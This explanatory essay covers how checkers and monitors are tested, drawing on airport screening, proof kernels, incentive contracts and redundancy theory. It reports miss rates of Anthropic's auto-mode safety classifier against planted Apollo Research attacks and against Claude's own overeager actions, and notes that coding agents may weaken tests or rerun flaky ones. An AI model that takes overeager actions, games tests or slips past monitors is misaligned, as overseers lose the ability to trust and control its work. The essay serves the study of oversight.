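Airport researchers have the same worry. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, warn that some of the inserted images look artificial, which could undermine the method because a screener might notice an odd edge rather than the bomb. They studied the effect in a simulated screening task using images from an international airport.

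The results for auto mode give the objection some support.

| Test cases | Where the bad actions came from | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Data leaks | Generated artificially | 5.7% |
| Attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic improved the classifier | Inserted into records of real coding sessions | 7% |
| Dangerous commands in the study of paid testers | Swapped in by the study's organisers | 11% |
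| Overeager actions | Claude, in employees' sessions | 17% |
| Routine-job scenarios | Claude, responding to test requests | 81% |

The two highest miss rates are for actions that Claude itself chose. But the rates are hard to compare, and none of them is auto mode's overall miss rate. The kinds of misbehaviour differ, the tests probably didn't all use the same version of the classifier, and the 81% includes actions that never reached it. Planted errors can also be harder to catch than real ones. Anthropic describes Apollo's attacks as more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, and warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

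Even a collection of real errors leaves out the ones nobody noticed, which may be the hardest to catch. Anthropic says the 52 overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards.

It is better to compare the catch rates for planted and real cases directly. Monichetti and Snyder (2000) planned such a test for the US Federal Aviation Administration in *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation*, in which screeners would look for both real and fictional threat items. The shop can make this comparison with figures it already has. If the rules program catches 95% of the planted refunds but, based on the accountant's sample, an estimated 42% to 77% of the real bad ones, then the planted refunds are too easy to catch.

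### When the answer key is wrong

All these tests assume that somebody knows which cases are bad, and that assumption can be badly wrong even for widely used tests. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) examined two benchmarks for AI systems that turn a question into a database query. Zhang reports that experts found errors in 52.8% of the first (about 263 of 498 distinct examples) and 62.8% of the second (about 76 of the 121 examples with public reference answers), and that correcting them changed the ranking of the systems. The percentages vary between versions of the study, but a narrow lead on a test like this is a poor reason to choose a system.

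An inaccurate answer key can also make a safety limit unreliable. In another case Zhang describes, a system was supposed to decline enough questions to keep its risk of error to 10%. Its developers had set the limit using labels obtained by running the queries. When experts labelled the answers without knowing the system's verdicts, the actual risk was 17% to 20%.

Different keys can make different kinds of errors. *AuraForge* (2026) sorted 179 wrong verdicts from tests meant to detect security holes in code. Human-written tests produced 136 of them, and 106 of those were false rejects, some because the test demanded a feature unrelated to security. Automatically written tests produced the other 43, of which 25 were false accepts. Fourteen of their checks were vacuous, nine of them for a single project whose code relies on external services. A developer who used the human-written tests as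 a key would often count secure programs as failures, while one who used the automatic tests would more often miss security holes.

When errors are rare, even a good key can distort the result. Suppose the accountant re-examines all 970 approvals and finds the 20 real misses, but also wrongly condemns 1% of the 950 good refunds. That adds nine or ten false misses, so the program's catch rate appears to be about 50% instead of 60%. A second person could quickly reread the 30 or so files the accountant condemned, but would also have to sample the files the accountant passed to find bad refunds the accountant overlooked.

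### Asking the same question again

An AI checker may give different verdicts on the same refund, so a tester can check its consistency by running it several times. If it approves the refund in three out of five runs, the outcome depends partly on chance. This test needs no answer key, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because a checker that approves everything is perfectly consistent. The test is also useless for the rules program, which always gives the same verdict on the same data.

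Repeated checks of the same case are more informative when the tester knows the case is bad, because they can then reveal correlated misses and blind spots. By Han's rule of thumb, *R* verdicts on an error aren't enough to tell whether it always gets through or is caught about 1/*R* of the time. With 1,000 verdicts, a tester could check 500 errors twice each, which would give a good estimate of the correlation, or 20 errors 50 times each, which would show whether any of them nearly always gets through.

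### Waiting to see what happens

Later outcomes, such as the reverts that the Claude Code team tracks, are useful evidence because they don't depend on the checker's judgement. But outcomes arrive late, and many mistakes never produce one. Suppose the shop's courier reconciles its delivery records every three months, which exposes a quarter of the bad refunds the shop paid, or about 5 a month. If the number drops to 2 one month, the checker may have improved, but a count of 2 or lower would happen by chance about one month in eight. The shop also can't see what would have come to light if it had paid a refund it refused, so it learns of a false reject only if the customer complains and proves the claim.

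### From a flag rate to an error rate

Organisations often report how much their checkers flag. Anthropic, for example, reported that the share of its code changes receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced automated review. Some of the increase must come from real bugs that people had been missing, but the flag rate alone doesn't show how much.

With the checker's error rates, it is possible to work backwards, as Jain and colleagues did from approval rates. Write *r* for the share of cases flagged, *s* for the *sensitivity* (the share of bad cases that the checker flags) and *t* for the *specificity* (the share of good cases that it passes). The true share of bad cases is then

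(*r* + *t* − 1) / (*s* + *t* − 1).

If a checker with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 10% of refunds, the true share of bad refunds is (0.10 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 6.7%. Out of 1,000 refunds, about 67 are bad. The checker catches 53 of them, misses 13 or 14, and wrongly flags 47 good refunds.

The answer depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. The same 10% flag rate would mean that no refunds were bad if the specificity were 90%, and that just over 10% were bad if it were 98%. If the tester had estimated the specificity from 100 good refunds and the checker had flagged 5 of them, the data would be compatible with almost that whole range.

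In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply this correction to AI judges and calculate confidence intervals that account for uncertainty in both the flag rate and the error rates. Estimating the error rates requires human-labelled cases. The correction still works if bad cases become more or less common, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. If the error rates depend on something measurable, such as answer length, Lee and colleagues suggest grouping cases by that feature and correcting each group separately.

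The correction isn't always worth making. On Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of chatbot answers, none of the judges that Lee and colleagues evaluated was accurate enough for its corrected estimate to beat a direct estimate of quality made with the same human labelling budget. A shop with a mediocre checker might do better to ignore the flag rate and have its accountant review a sample of refunds.

### A checker that has gone quiet

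The rules program normally refuses about 3% of refunds, so a long run of approvals could be a sign that it has broken and is approving everything. An alarm set to go off after 100 approvals in a row would give a false alarm about once every 670 refunds, or more than once a month. A working program would approve a given set of 100 refunds only about 5% of the time, but the alarm checks for a run after every refund, so it has many chances to go off by mistake. Waiting for 300 approvals in a row cuts false alarms to about one in 26 years, but a broken program would then go unnoticed for about nine days, while the shop paid about 15 bad refunds.

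A planted case is much faster. Once an hour, the shop could submit a refund for an order that doesn't exist, and raise an alarm if the rules program approves it. The payment system would need to recognise the fake so that no money goes out, but the rules program must not. This test shows only that the program is running and can refuse something, so it would not reveal a drop in the catch rate from 60% to 40%.

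The alarm also has to distinguish an approval from a missing verdict. If the payment system treats a timeout as approval, the log may look normal apart from the missing refusals. Running the alarm outside the checker is safer, since a crash could otherwise stop both.

### How the Claude Code team tests its code

Claude writes and reviews most of Claude Code, so the team needs evidence beyond Claude's opinion of the code. *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) recommends three kinds of test, each with a different source for the right answer.

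*End-to-end tests* go through a feature as a user would, for example by adding an item to a basket and paying for it. Osmani considers them the most valuable tests because a broken feature is unlikely to pass them. A test of one small part can pass while the feature is broken, if the agent's work and the test reflect the same misunderstanding of the task.

*Property tests* start from a rule that should always hold, for example that an account balance never goes below zero. A program then generates thousands of inputs to try to break it. The inputs don't come from the agent that wrote the code, so they can include cases it would not have thought of.

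In a *differential test*, a team runs an old system and its replacement on the same inputs, either random ones or a sample of real traffic, and investigates any difference. The team keeps a list of intended differences so that it doesn't count them as faults. It uses the old system's output as the correct answer, including any errors caused by the old system's bugs.

Osmani also warns against flaky tests, which sometimes fail for no good reason, because agents learn to rerun them instead of fixing the code. In one internal trial on generating structured files, a separate grader with written criteria improved success by up to 10 percentage points. This gain is a good reason to use a grader, but it only measures how much the producer improved and doesn't show how many bad files the grader let through.

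An agent could also make a test pass by weakening it. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* advises programmers to save a test before asking Claude for the fix, then block edits to the test file while Claude works. Anthropic calls a passing result proof that the bug is gone. That is fair for the case in the test, but the bug may remain in cases the test doesn't cover.

### Who should hold the hidden cases

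An agent or developer who can't edit a test can still read it and write code that passes only those cases. The people who build the producer or the checker therefore shouldn't see the cases used to measure it. QinetiQ creates and manages the images for the UK's airport tests, so the screeners' managers don't choose them.

But developers need to see some failures to fix them, so Apollo Research and Anthropic used two sets of attacks in a two-week pilot. Apollo showed Anthropic one set of successful attacks, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. Apollo then tested it on a second set that Anthropic never had access to. Anthropic reports that auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement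 on the second set is more convincing because Anthropic could not have tuned the classifier to those attacks.

A hidden set becomes less reliable with repeated use, because developers who keep changing a checker until its score goes up can end up fitting it to the hidden cases without ever seeing them. In the refund shop, the tester could keep the hidden refunds where neither the model's developers nor the policy manager can read them, report only the totals, and replace some cases after each round. Bad refunds that the accountant finds among the shop's payments would be good replacements, because they are real errors that the producer made and the rules program missed. They shouldn't make up the whole set, though, because testing the program only on its past misses would make it look worse than it is.

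## Where does the chain of checkers end?

The refund shop's tester plants bad refunds to measure how many the rules program misses. A lazy tester might plant only easy ones, so the accountant checks the tester. An outside auditor could check the accountant, but then someone would have to check the auditor. If a checker deserves trust only after something else has checked it, the shop needs an endless chain of checkers, which philosophers call a *regress*. Real chains are finite, so nothing checks the last checker. Adding an outside evaluator, like those now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, adds another checker that would itself need checking.

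Designers can end the chain in at least four ways: make the last checker small enough for people to inspect, build it so that its faults are visible, have the parties check one another, or rely on events and appeals that no checker controls. All four face a limit found in the early theory of computers.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Early computers contained thousands of vacuum tubes, any of which could fail. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures published in 1956, von Neumann (1952) asked how reliable a machine could be if every part sometimes gave the wrong output. He assumed that each part fails with probability ε on each operation, independently of everything else.

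Left alone, such errors pile up. Suppose a memory cell stores a yes or no by passing it round a loop, and gets it wrong with probability ε each time. After *s* rounds, the chance that it still holds the right value is

½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^*s*.

With ε at 1%, that is about 57% after 100 rounds, hardly better than tossing a coin.

One remedy is to build three copies of the machine and take a majority vote. If each copy is wrong with probability η, and the part that counts the votes fails with probability ε, the result is wrong with probability

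η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If each vote-counting part fails 1% of the time (ε = 1%) and each copy is wrong 10% of the time, one vote cuts the error rate to 3.7%. Tripling everything again and voting on the results cuts it to 1.4%, and a third round cuts it to just under 1.1%. More rounds can never bring it below 1%, because the answer always comes from a final vote-counting part that fails 1% of the time. If ε is a sixth or more, voting doesn't help, and repeated rounds push the error rate towards 50%.

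The refund shop has the same problem. If the program that collects the verdicts records one refusal in 1,000 as an approval, the shop will pay about one in 1,000 bad refund requests, even with perfect checkers.

Von Neumann showed that a system can avoid this by having no single last part. Each message travels on a bundle of wires instead of one. If at least 93% of the wires are on, the message is yes, and if at most 7% are on, it is no. Anything in between is a malfunction. With parts that fail 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions in about 3% of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 in fewer than one in a billion. But he calculated that a computer with 2,500 tubes would need about 14,000 times as many parts to run for eight hours between errors.

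Even then, something has to read the bundle. If 10,000 wires end at one switch that sends the customer £40, the payment is again no more reliable than that switch. *Self correcting two dimensional arrays* (Gacs, 1989) makes a related point about whole computers. A computer in which every part is unreliable has to do a huge amount of work in parallel, so a design that does one step at a time has to assume that some part never fails.

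The calculation also assumes that failures are unrelated, and von Neumann himself called his assumptions about failures unrealistic. Ten thousand copies of one AI model would probably all classify the same forged photograph as genuine. More than 93% of the wires would then carry the wrong answer, and the bundle would appear to be working correctly.

### A last checker small enough to read

If the last part sets the limit, it makes sense to keep that part simple and work hard to get it right. Mathematicians do this with *proof assistants*, such as the widely used Lean, which check proofs written in a formal language. A formal proof can run to many thousands of lines, with contributions from people, search programs and AI models. None of these contributors has to be trustworthy, because the finished proof goes to the *kernel*, a small program that contains only the basic rules of the logic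 and checks every step against them. A bad search program can still waste time, but a sound kernel will reject any invalid proof it produces.

This works because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but anybody can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm them.

A kernel can still contain a *soundness bug*, which lets it accept a proof of something false. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so one such bug could be enough to "prove" any statement. Lean's users can guard against this by exporting a proof and running it through a re-checker, a separately written program that does the kernel's job again. This is a good second check by the standards of this subject, because the two programs can share very little code. But both implement the same logic, and their programmers could misunderstand a difficult rule in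 the same way, as several of Knight and Leveson's students did with a piece of geometry.

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency. So the chain of checkers ends with people who have read the kernel and believe that its rules are sound. This is much better than ending with a language model, because a specialist can read the kernel's few thousand lines of code, while nobody can read a model's weights in the same way.

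### What the Yang–Mills proof left to people

In October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-written proof, checked in Lean, that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists as a well-defined mathematical object. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. According to the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, the physicist David Gross chairs a group interpreting the result.

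On 3 November, the five members of a committee reviewing a computer-checked proof explained that they were comparing the definitions and the statement of the problem with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal proof with the informal version (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). Lean can't make these comparisons, because its kernel confirms only that a theorem follows from the definitions in the file, whatever those definitions are.

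In a later statement, on 25 November, Douglas and colleagues reported that the theorem OpenAI had first offered was a bit too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. Checking the proof's validity was never the hard part for them, since that is something "a computer settles". They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, another fault that kernels don't check for.

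An amateur's project shows the gap between the two questions more clearly. *New Member* (Washburn, 2025), a post on a forum for Lean users, announced a formal proof of Yang–Mills existence and the "mass gap", a companion problem. The proof had 9,250 lines, used none of Lean's placeholders for missing steps, and rested on Washburn's own framework, Recognition Science. Its final theorem asserts that certain objects satisfy a condition named "is_pure_su3_ym", but the name is only a label in Lean. The kernel would accept a correct derivation whether the condition behind that name is as strict as a physicist would want or so loose that almost anything meets it.

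The refund shop could build something like a kernel. The language model would have to submit an order number, a delivery date and a search for earlier refunds, and a program of perhaps 30 lines would confirm each item against the records before paying. Whatever the model did, a payment could break those conditions only if the program or the records were wrong. But the records don't show whether the kettle was broken. CrowdStrike's validator also correctly compared new files with a definitions file, but the definitions file was wrong. A small last checker protects against errors in reasoning but not against a bad definition of what counts as correct. It is also little use for decisions where nobody can write that definition.

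For those questions, the last checker in the Yang–Mills case was the committee. OpenAI had given it the proof materials, and the committee's decision to withhold them during the review caused considerable controversy. Douglas and colleagues still think a short delay is valuable, but they concluded that the group applying such a policy shouldn't also set it. They released all the remaining material, marked as unassessed, so other experts can now check the committee's work as well as OpenAI's.

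### Two wires instead of one

A different approach is to assume that the last checker will sometimes break and design it so that its failures are visible. Suppose the rules program sends its verdict on a single wire, with 1 for "pay" and 0 for "refuse". If a fault sticks the wire at 1, the shop pays every refund, and the signal looks exactly like a run of good claims.

Now suppose the circuit sends its verdict on two wires that should always carry opposite values, with 10 meaning "pay" and 01 meaning "refuse". A healthy circuit never produces 00 or 11, so the payment system stops and raises an alarm if it receives either.

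| Fault | When the verdict is "pay" | When the verdict is "refuse" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10, pays | 01, refuses |
| First wire stuck at 1 | 10, pays | 11, alarm |
| First wire stuck at 0 | 00, alarm | 01, refuses |
| Second wire stuck at 1 | 11, alarm | 01, refuses |
| Second wire stuck at 0 | 10, pays | 00, alarm |

No single stuck wire can turn a refusal into a payment, and every stuck wire sets off the alarm in at least one ordinary case. Engineers call a circuit with these two properties *self-checking*. Von Neumann's bundles work similarly on a larger scale, with everything between 7% and 93% acting as the alarm.

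The circuit that watches the wires can be self-checking too. Take two pairs of wires, (*a*, *a*′) and (*b*, *b*′), and merge them into a third pair:

*z* = (*a* and *b*) or (*a*′ and *b*′)

*z*′ = (*a* and *b*′) or (*a*′ and *b*).

If the two wires in each original pair differ, as they should, then *z* and *z*′ also differ. If either pair has become 00 or 11, *z* and *z*′ are equal. The new pair shows only whether the wires are healthy and doesn't carry a verdict. An engineer can repeat the step until hundreds of pairs are reduced to one. If *z* and *z*′ come from separate gates, one broken gate can corrupt only one of them, so the result is either the correct pair or an alarm. The checker therefore doesn't need another checker, at least for single faults.

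That condition is easy to violate. An engineer might save money by producing the second wire from the first with an inverter, which turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. The two wires would then disagree even when the first was wrong, so the alarm would never sound for a fault in the verdict.

Faults can also accumulate. If the first wire sticks at 1, the fault stays hidden until a refund should be refused, which happens about once a day in the shop. If the second wire sticks at 0 before then, the output is always 10 and the shop pays every refund. The scheme therefore depends on ordinary traffic exposing one fault before the next occurs, and planting a bad refund every hour would help expose faults sooner.

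The largest gap is that the wires transmit a mistaken verdict in the same way as a correct one. If the checker accepts a forged photograph as real, it sends a valid 10. The same gap exists in an AI version, in which the shop asks a model in separate sessions whether a refund meets the policy and whether it breaks the policy, and treats two yeses or two noes as a malfunction. This would expose a model that agrees with whatever it is asked, but a model that has misunderstood the policy could give two consistent, wrong answers.

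### Paying the monitor to look

Unlike circuits, people can decide not to check. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) studies how to pay someone for checking when nobody else can see whether they did it. In the working-paper version, Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. If she pays him a flat wage, he can skip the count. If she pays a bonus for finding a mismatch, he can invent one, and if she pays a bonus when the till matches the bills, he can always report that it does.

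Rahman suggests that Ann sometimes secretly take money from the till. She pays Bob for reporting a mismatch on the nights when she took money, and for reporting none on the other nights. Bob can't be sure of his pay unless he counts.

Suppose counting takes $10 worth of effort from Bob, and Ann takes money one night in ten. She pays $110 for a correct report of a mismatch and $12 for a correct report of a clean till.

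| What Bob does | Average pay | After the cost of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Counts and tells the truth | $21.80 | $11.80 |
| Doesn't count, reports a clean till | $10.80 | $10.80 |
| Doesn't count, reports a mismatch | $11.00 | $11.00 |

So Bob does best by counting. In general, if counting costs him *c* and Ann takes money on a fraction *q* of nights, she has to pay him more than *c*/*q* for correctly reporting a mismatch and more than *c*/(1 − *q*) for correctly reporting that there is none.

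The formal model works the same way with a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson. The owner usually asks Friday to work but occasionally, in secret, asks him to shirk. Robinson earns money only if his report matches the instruction Friday received. Friday earns money only if the owner asked him to work and asked Robinson to monitor, and Robinson confirms that Friday worked. Robinson doesn't have to monitor every day. If he monitors one day in five, the owner can pay Friday five times as much on those days.

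Airports, police forces and shops already use versions of this. Rahman cites mystery shoppers, covert tests of baggage screeners, and wallets of marked money that internal investigators left near patrol officers. All three are seeded errors, which can motivate a checker as well as measure the checker's performance. The paid testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study had no stake in their answers, and might have read more carefully under a contract like Bob's.

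The contract stops the regress because Ann already knows the answer on the nights that test Bob, so she doesn't need a second employee to watch him. Bob might still look for a shortcut. Ann can design the payments to make any shortcut that would ever change his reports unprofitable. If a shortcut would never change them, whatever anyone does to the till, it catches theft as well as counting does and she has no reason to object. Bob might then take a shortcut within that shortcut, and so on, but Rahman proves that this sequence also ends under reasonable assumptions, such as a finite number of possible actions.

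### What the contract assumes

Real theft complicates the arrangement. On nights when Ann leaves the till alone, her rule is to pay Bob for reporting that nothing is missing, even if a waiter has stolen from it. Bob can't tell who caused a shortfall, so with the payments above, he gains by reporting it only if he thinks there is at least about a 10% chance that Ann took the money. This works in a restaurant with little theft, but if the staff steal most nights, Ann would have to take money more often or pay Bob for real discoveries once she had confirmed them.

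The payments can also become very large. If Ann wanted to take money on only one night in 100, she would have to offer more than $1,000 for each mismatch that Bob correctly reported. Rahman acknowledges that the payments must grow without limit as the worker gets closer to always working and the monitor to rarely having to look, and that such large payments may be unrealistic. The owner also loses some output whenever Friday shirks on request.

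Collusion is the biggest weakness. If Friday shares his instruction from the owner with Robinson, both can get paid without making any effort. Rahman offers some reassurance, since the two could also ignore each other's messages, and a variant of the contract gives Friday no reason to tell Robinson the truth unless he is paid. But no version of the contract for these two people can stop Robinson from paying Friday for the information.

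The owner has to be honest too. Ann could save $110 by denying that she had touched the till, so she needs a way to prove afterwards what she did, such as a sealed note written in advance.

### Guards in a circle

The economist Leonid Hurwicz took up the same question in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). The lecture begins with Juvenal's untrustworthy guards and contrasts them with Plato's view, several centuries earlier, that it was absurd to think a city's guardians should need oversight.

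*Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) describes Hurwicz's proposal to arrange the monitors in a circle instead of a row. B monitors A, C monitors how well B does it, and A monitors C, so nobody is last. But everybody has some power over their own monitor, so all three can agree to be lenient with one another. Von Neumann's circuits had a similar danger. When a signal could travel back to the part that had produced it, errors could persist and reinforce one another instead of cancelling out.

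Strulovici shows that a straight row also has trouble with bribes, using a model in which each monitor investigates the one before. Suppose a wrongdoer faces a $100 fine. The monitor who catches him needs a reward of at least $100 for reporting it, because otherwise the wrongdoer can pay more for silence. But a monitor who can earn $100 for an accusation may make one up. To deter that, the expected fine for a false accusation has to be at least $100. If the next monitor always investigates but detects only 80% of false accusations, the fine has to be $125. That monitor then needs a reward of at least $125, and the fine one level up is about $156. Ten levels after the first, the amount is over $900, and it keeps growing.

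No organisation has an unlimited budget, so the payments have to stop growing at some level. A monitor at that level has no reason to investigate honestly. The monitor below knows this and so has no reason to either, and the same reasoning applies to every monitor further down. Strulovici proves that when rewards are bounded, detection is imperfect and neighbouring monitors can bribe each other, no monitor in the row investigates truthfully in any equilibrium without collusion.

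The theorem assumes that monitors care only about money. Strulovici concludes that institutions depend on some people behaving ethically, which partly agrees with Plato. He also suggests that using two or more monitors at each level might make bribery harder. The shop could try to make bribery harder fairly cheaply by changing its outside accountant from time to time, so that nobody knows in advance whom to bribe.

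### Outcomes and appeals

When every checker in a chain could be mistaken or corrupt, it helps to have evidence that none of them produces. CrowdStrike's validator approved a bad file, but it couldn't control whether the computers crashed. American regulators used a similar outcome, patient survival, to monitor organ transplant centres. They flagged centres whose survival rates fell below a threshold for a rigorous review that could end their Medicare contracts and even close them, according to Akin and Heumann (2026).

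Outcomes are noisy, however. Suppose a good centre's patients have a 90% chance of surviving, a poor centre's have 80%, and each centre does 20 transplants a year. If the regulator flags any centre where fewer than 80% survive, it will flag the good centre about 4% of the time and the poor one about 37% of the time. It would miss the poor centre in most years, so a flag is better used to start a review than to close a centre. Although no checker controls whether a patient lives, a centre could also raise its survival rate by turning away the sickest patients, who would then not appear in its figures.

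An *appeal* lets the person affected by a decision take it to someone else who can overturn it. The appellant has a strong motive to look for errors and often has evidence the organisation lacks. In Robodebt, the tribunal ruled on averaging because one recipient brought a case.

People appeal only decisions they object to, so appeals find false rejects and almost never false accepts. They miss many false rejects too. If the shop wrongly refuses 40 customers in a year, a quarter of them appeal, and the tribunal is right 90% of the time, nine get their money and 31 don't. Many people never answered Robodebt's letters either, so silence does not necessarily mean agreement.

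The organisation must also act on an appeal for it to end the chain. In Robodebt, the department kept averaging for more than two years after the tribunal's ruling. The shop could avoid this by requiring the policy manager to respond to every successful appeal, either by changing the rule or by explaining in writing why the case was an exception. It could also have the accountant look for earlier refusals of the same kind.

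Some people who know about an error can't safely report it. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models a case in which a single informed person can report a possibly corrupt one, who can threaten to retaliate. Acting on every report, and only on reports, makes the threat more effective because any investigation reveals that the informant talked. Suppose instead that 1% of offices are reported each year, and an inspector investigates all of them plus a random 5% of the rest. Only about one investigation in six would then follow a report, so an investigation would no longer reveal that the informant had talked. The random investigations would also catch some of the wrongdoing that nobody had dared to report.

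## When does another layer make things worse?

Most repairs to a system of checks add something, such as a second gate, a tester or a random inspection. A new layer does harm when it brings a fault of its own, changes how people behave, or stops too many good decisions. Shared blind spots can make a layer useless, but they can't make it harmful by themselves. If two gates always miss the same bad refunds, the second wastes money but doesn't let any more of them through.

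After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards could make the sites less secure, for three reasons. A new guard might be working for the attackers, which he treated as a common cause of failure (*common-mode error*). Guards might leave the work to one another (*social shirking*), and people who feel safer might take more risks (*overcompensation*). He argued from theory and past cases, and did not claim that any site already had too many guards.

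### One engine too many

Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, illustrates the first problem with an imaginary and very unreliable aircraft. It can fly on one engine. Each engine has a 10% chance of failing during a flight, independently of the others, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With *n* engines, the chance of losing the aircraft is

(1 − 0.99^*n*) + 0.09^*n*,

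where the first part covers explosions and the second covers flights on which every engine stops without one exploding.

| Engines | At least one explodes | All stop, none explodes | Aircraft lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 0.07% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.007% | 3.9% |

The second engine helps a lot, but the third and fourth do more harm than good. Boeing made the same argument, with far more realistic probabilities, for giving its 777 two engines.

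An added guard can turn out to be a traitor, just as an added engine can explode. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* describes a man who was assassinated in 2011 by his principal security guard, a trusted confidant of seven years. Protective software can also cause harm. The computers that crashed in the July 2024 CrowdStrike failure were the ones that had the company's sensor, which was meant to protect them.

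### Perrow's argument

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argues that some systems will have accidents whatever precautions their designers take. He classifies systems on two scales. In a *linear* system, the parts are well separated and operators understand how they affect each other. In a *complex* system, the parts can interact in ways nobody planned. If a system is *loosely coupled*, operators can delay a step, change the order or find a substitute. If it is *tightly coupled*, each step has to follow the last with little slack.

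Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are dangerous because small faults can combine faster than anyone can work out what is happening. Extra warnings and safeguards may not help, since they also add parts and connections.

A safeguard caused an accident at the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan. Towards the end of construction, its builders added zirconium plates below the core as a safety upgrade, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof*. In October 1966, a piece that had broken off blocked 97% of the coolant flow to two fuel assemblies, which partly melted (Touran, 2022).

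The refund shop could have a small accident of this kind. Suppose the rules program is slow one morning, so the payment system resubmits each refund request. The fraud model treats repeated claims as a sign of fraud and refuses refunds to hundreds of honest customers. Resubmitting requests and flagging repeated claims are each sensible alone, and the shop might test each separately without finding the problem. If the shop held decisions for an hour before sending them, somebody would have time to notice.

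*Beyond Normal Accidents* accepts that these difficulties are real but calls Perrow's theory unnecessarily pessimistic about dealing with them. The theory is also hard to test, because a plant that has run safely for 40 years doesn't refute a prediction that it will eventually have an accident.

### What engineers say in reply

Civil aviation is a counterexample, because all airliners depend heavily on duplicated parts. Aircraft carriers are another. Researchers had generally concluded that organisations doing hazardous, tightly coupled work would eventually fail spectacularly. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) studied carriers' flight operations with that view in mind in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*. They identified redundancy as one of the main reasons such organisations succeed, and criticised managers who cut it for efficiency.

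Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argues that an earlier article in the same journal overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. He uses the service records of airliner engines to separate failures that one part inflicts on another from failures that an outside event causes in several parts. Volcanic ash, an outside cause, stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 in 1982. The fourth engine didn't help, but it didn't cause the failure either. One part did damage others in 1989, when the tail engine of a DC-10 exploded and its fragments cut all three hydraulic systems.

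Engineers can often contain the second kind of failure. US regulators require engine casings that can hold the shrapnel from a broken fan blade. Suppose such a casing made nine out of ten explosions harmless to Downer's imaginary aircraft. The risk of losing the aircraft would fall to 1.2% with two engines and 0.4% with four, so four engines would now be safer. The dispute is therefore partly about how well designers can contain the failures that a new part brings, and they have to judge that case by case.

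Parts that are otherwise separate can fail together when the same people work on them. On one three-engined Lockheed airliner, the same staff serviced all the engines and left the oil seals off every one. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft across wide oceans now have to use different people for the same job on each engine.

Hoepfer, Saleh and Marais (2009) argue in *On the value of redundancy subject to common-cause failures* that the value of another component depends on how common shared failures are, how many components there already are, and what the new one costs. They consider blanket criticism of redundancy misguided.

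Aviation's record only partly supports adding layers elsewhere. Downer points out that regulators rely less on calculations about redundancy than on long experience with similar aircraft, and that they require new designs to stay close to old ones. A company that puts four new AI checkers in a row has redundancy but lacks that experience.

### Leaving it to the next guard

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, examines the numbers behind Sagan's second mechanism. Sagan supposed that a guard working alone is 75% effective, and that each additional guard lowers everybody's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards fail independently and any one of them can stop an attack, *n* guards, each effective with probability *e*, stop it with probability 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*. Bunn changes only the assumption about shirking, so that each new guard multiplies everybody's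 effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95.

| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard | Each loses 15% of what is left | Each loses 5% of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, two guards are best and six are useless, whereas six are nearly perfect under the mildest assumption. Nobody had measured the effect, so the theory could not be used to tell which column was closest to the truth. Bunn thinks a collapse to zero is implausible, given how many sites employ large guard forces.

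Adding guards can also improve how the others perform. Some American guards said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might stand and fight. A larger force can also have enough people for a two-person rule in critical jobs, which makes a traitor less dangerous. Bunn recommends studying mock attacks to see how performance changes with numbers, although guards who know they are being tested may be less likely to shirk.

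*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) used a computer simulation to test whether adding guards can reduce security. In the simulation, infiltrators could make a larger guard force less secure, while shirking made it inefficient and worsened the effect of infiltrators. But the simulation kept supervisory capacity fixed as the number of guards grew, and assumed that stretched supervision makes infiltration easier. The result therefore shows that the argument is internally consistent, but not that real sites behave this way.

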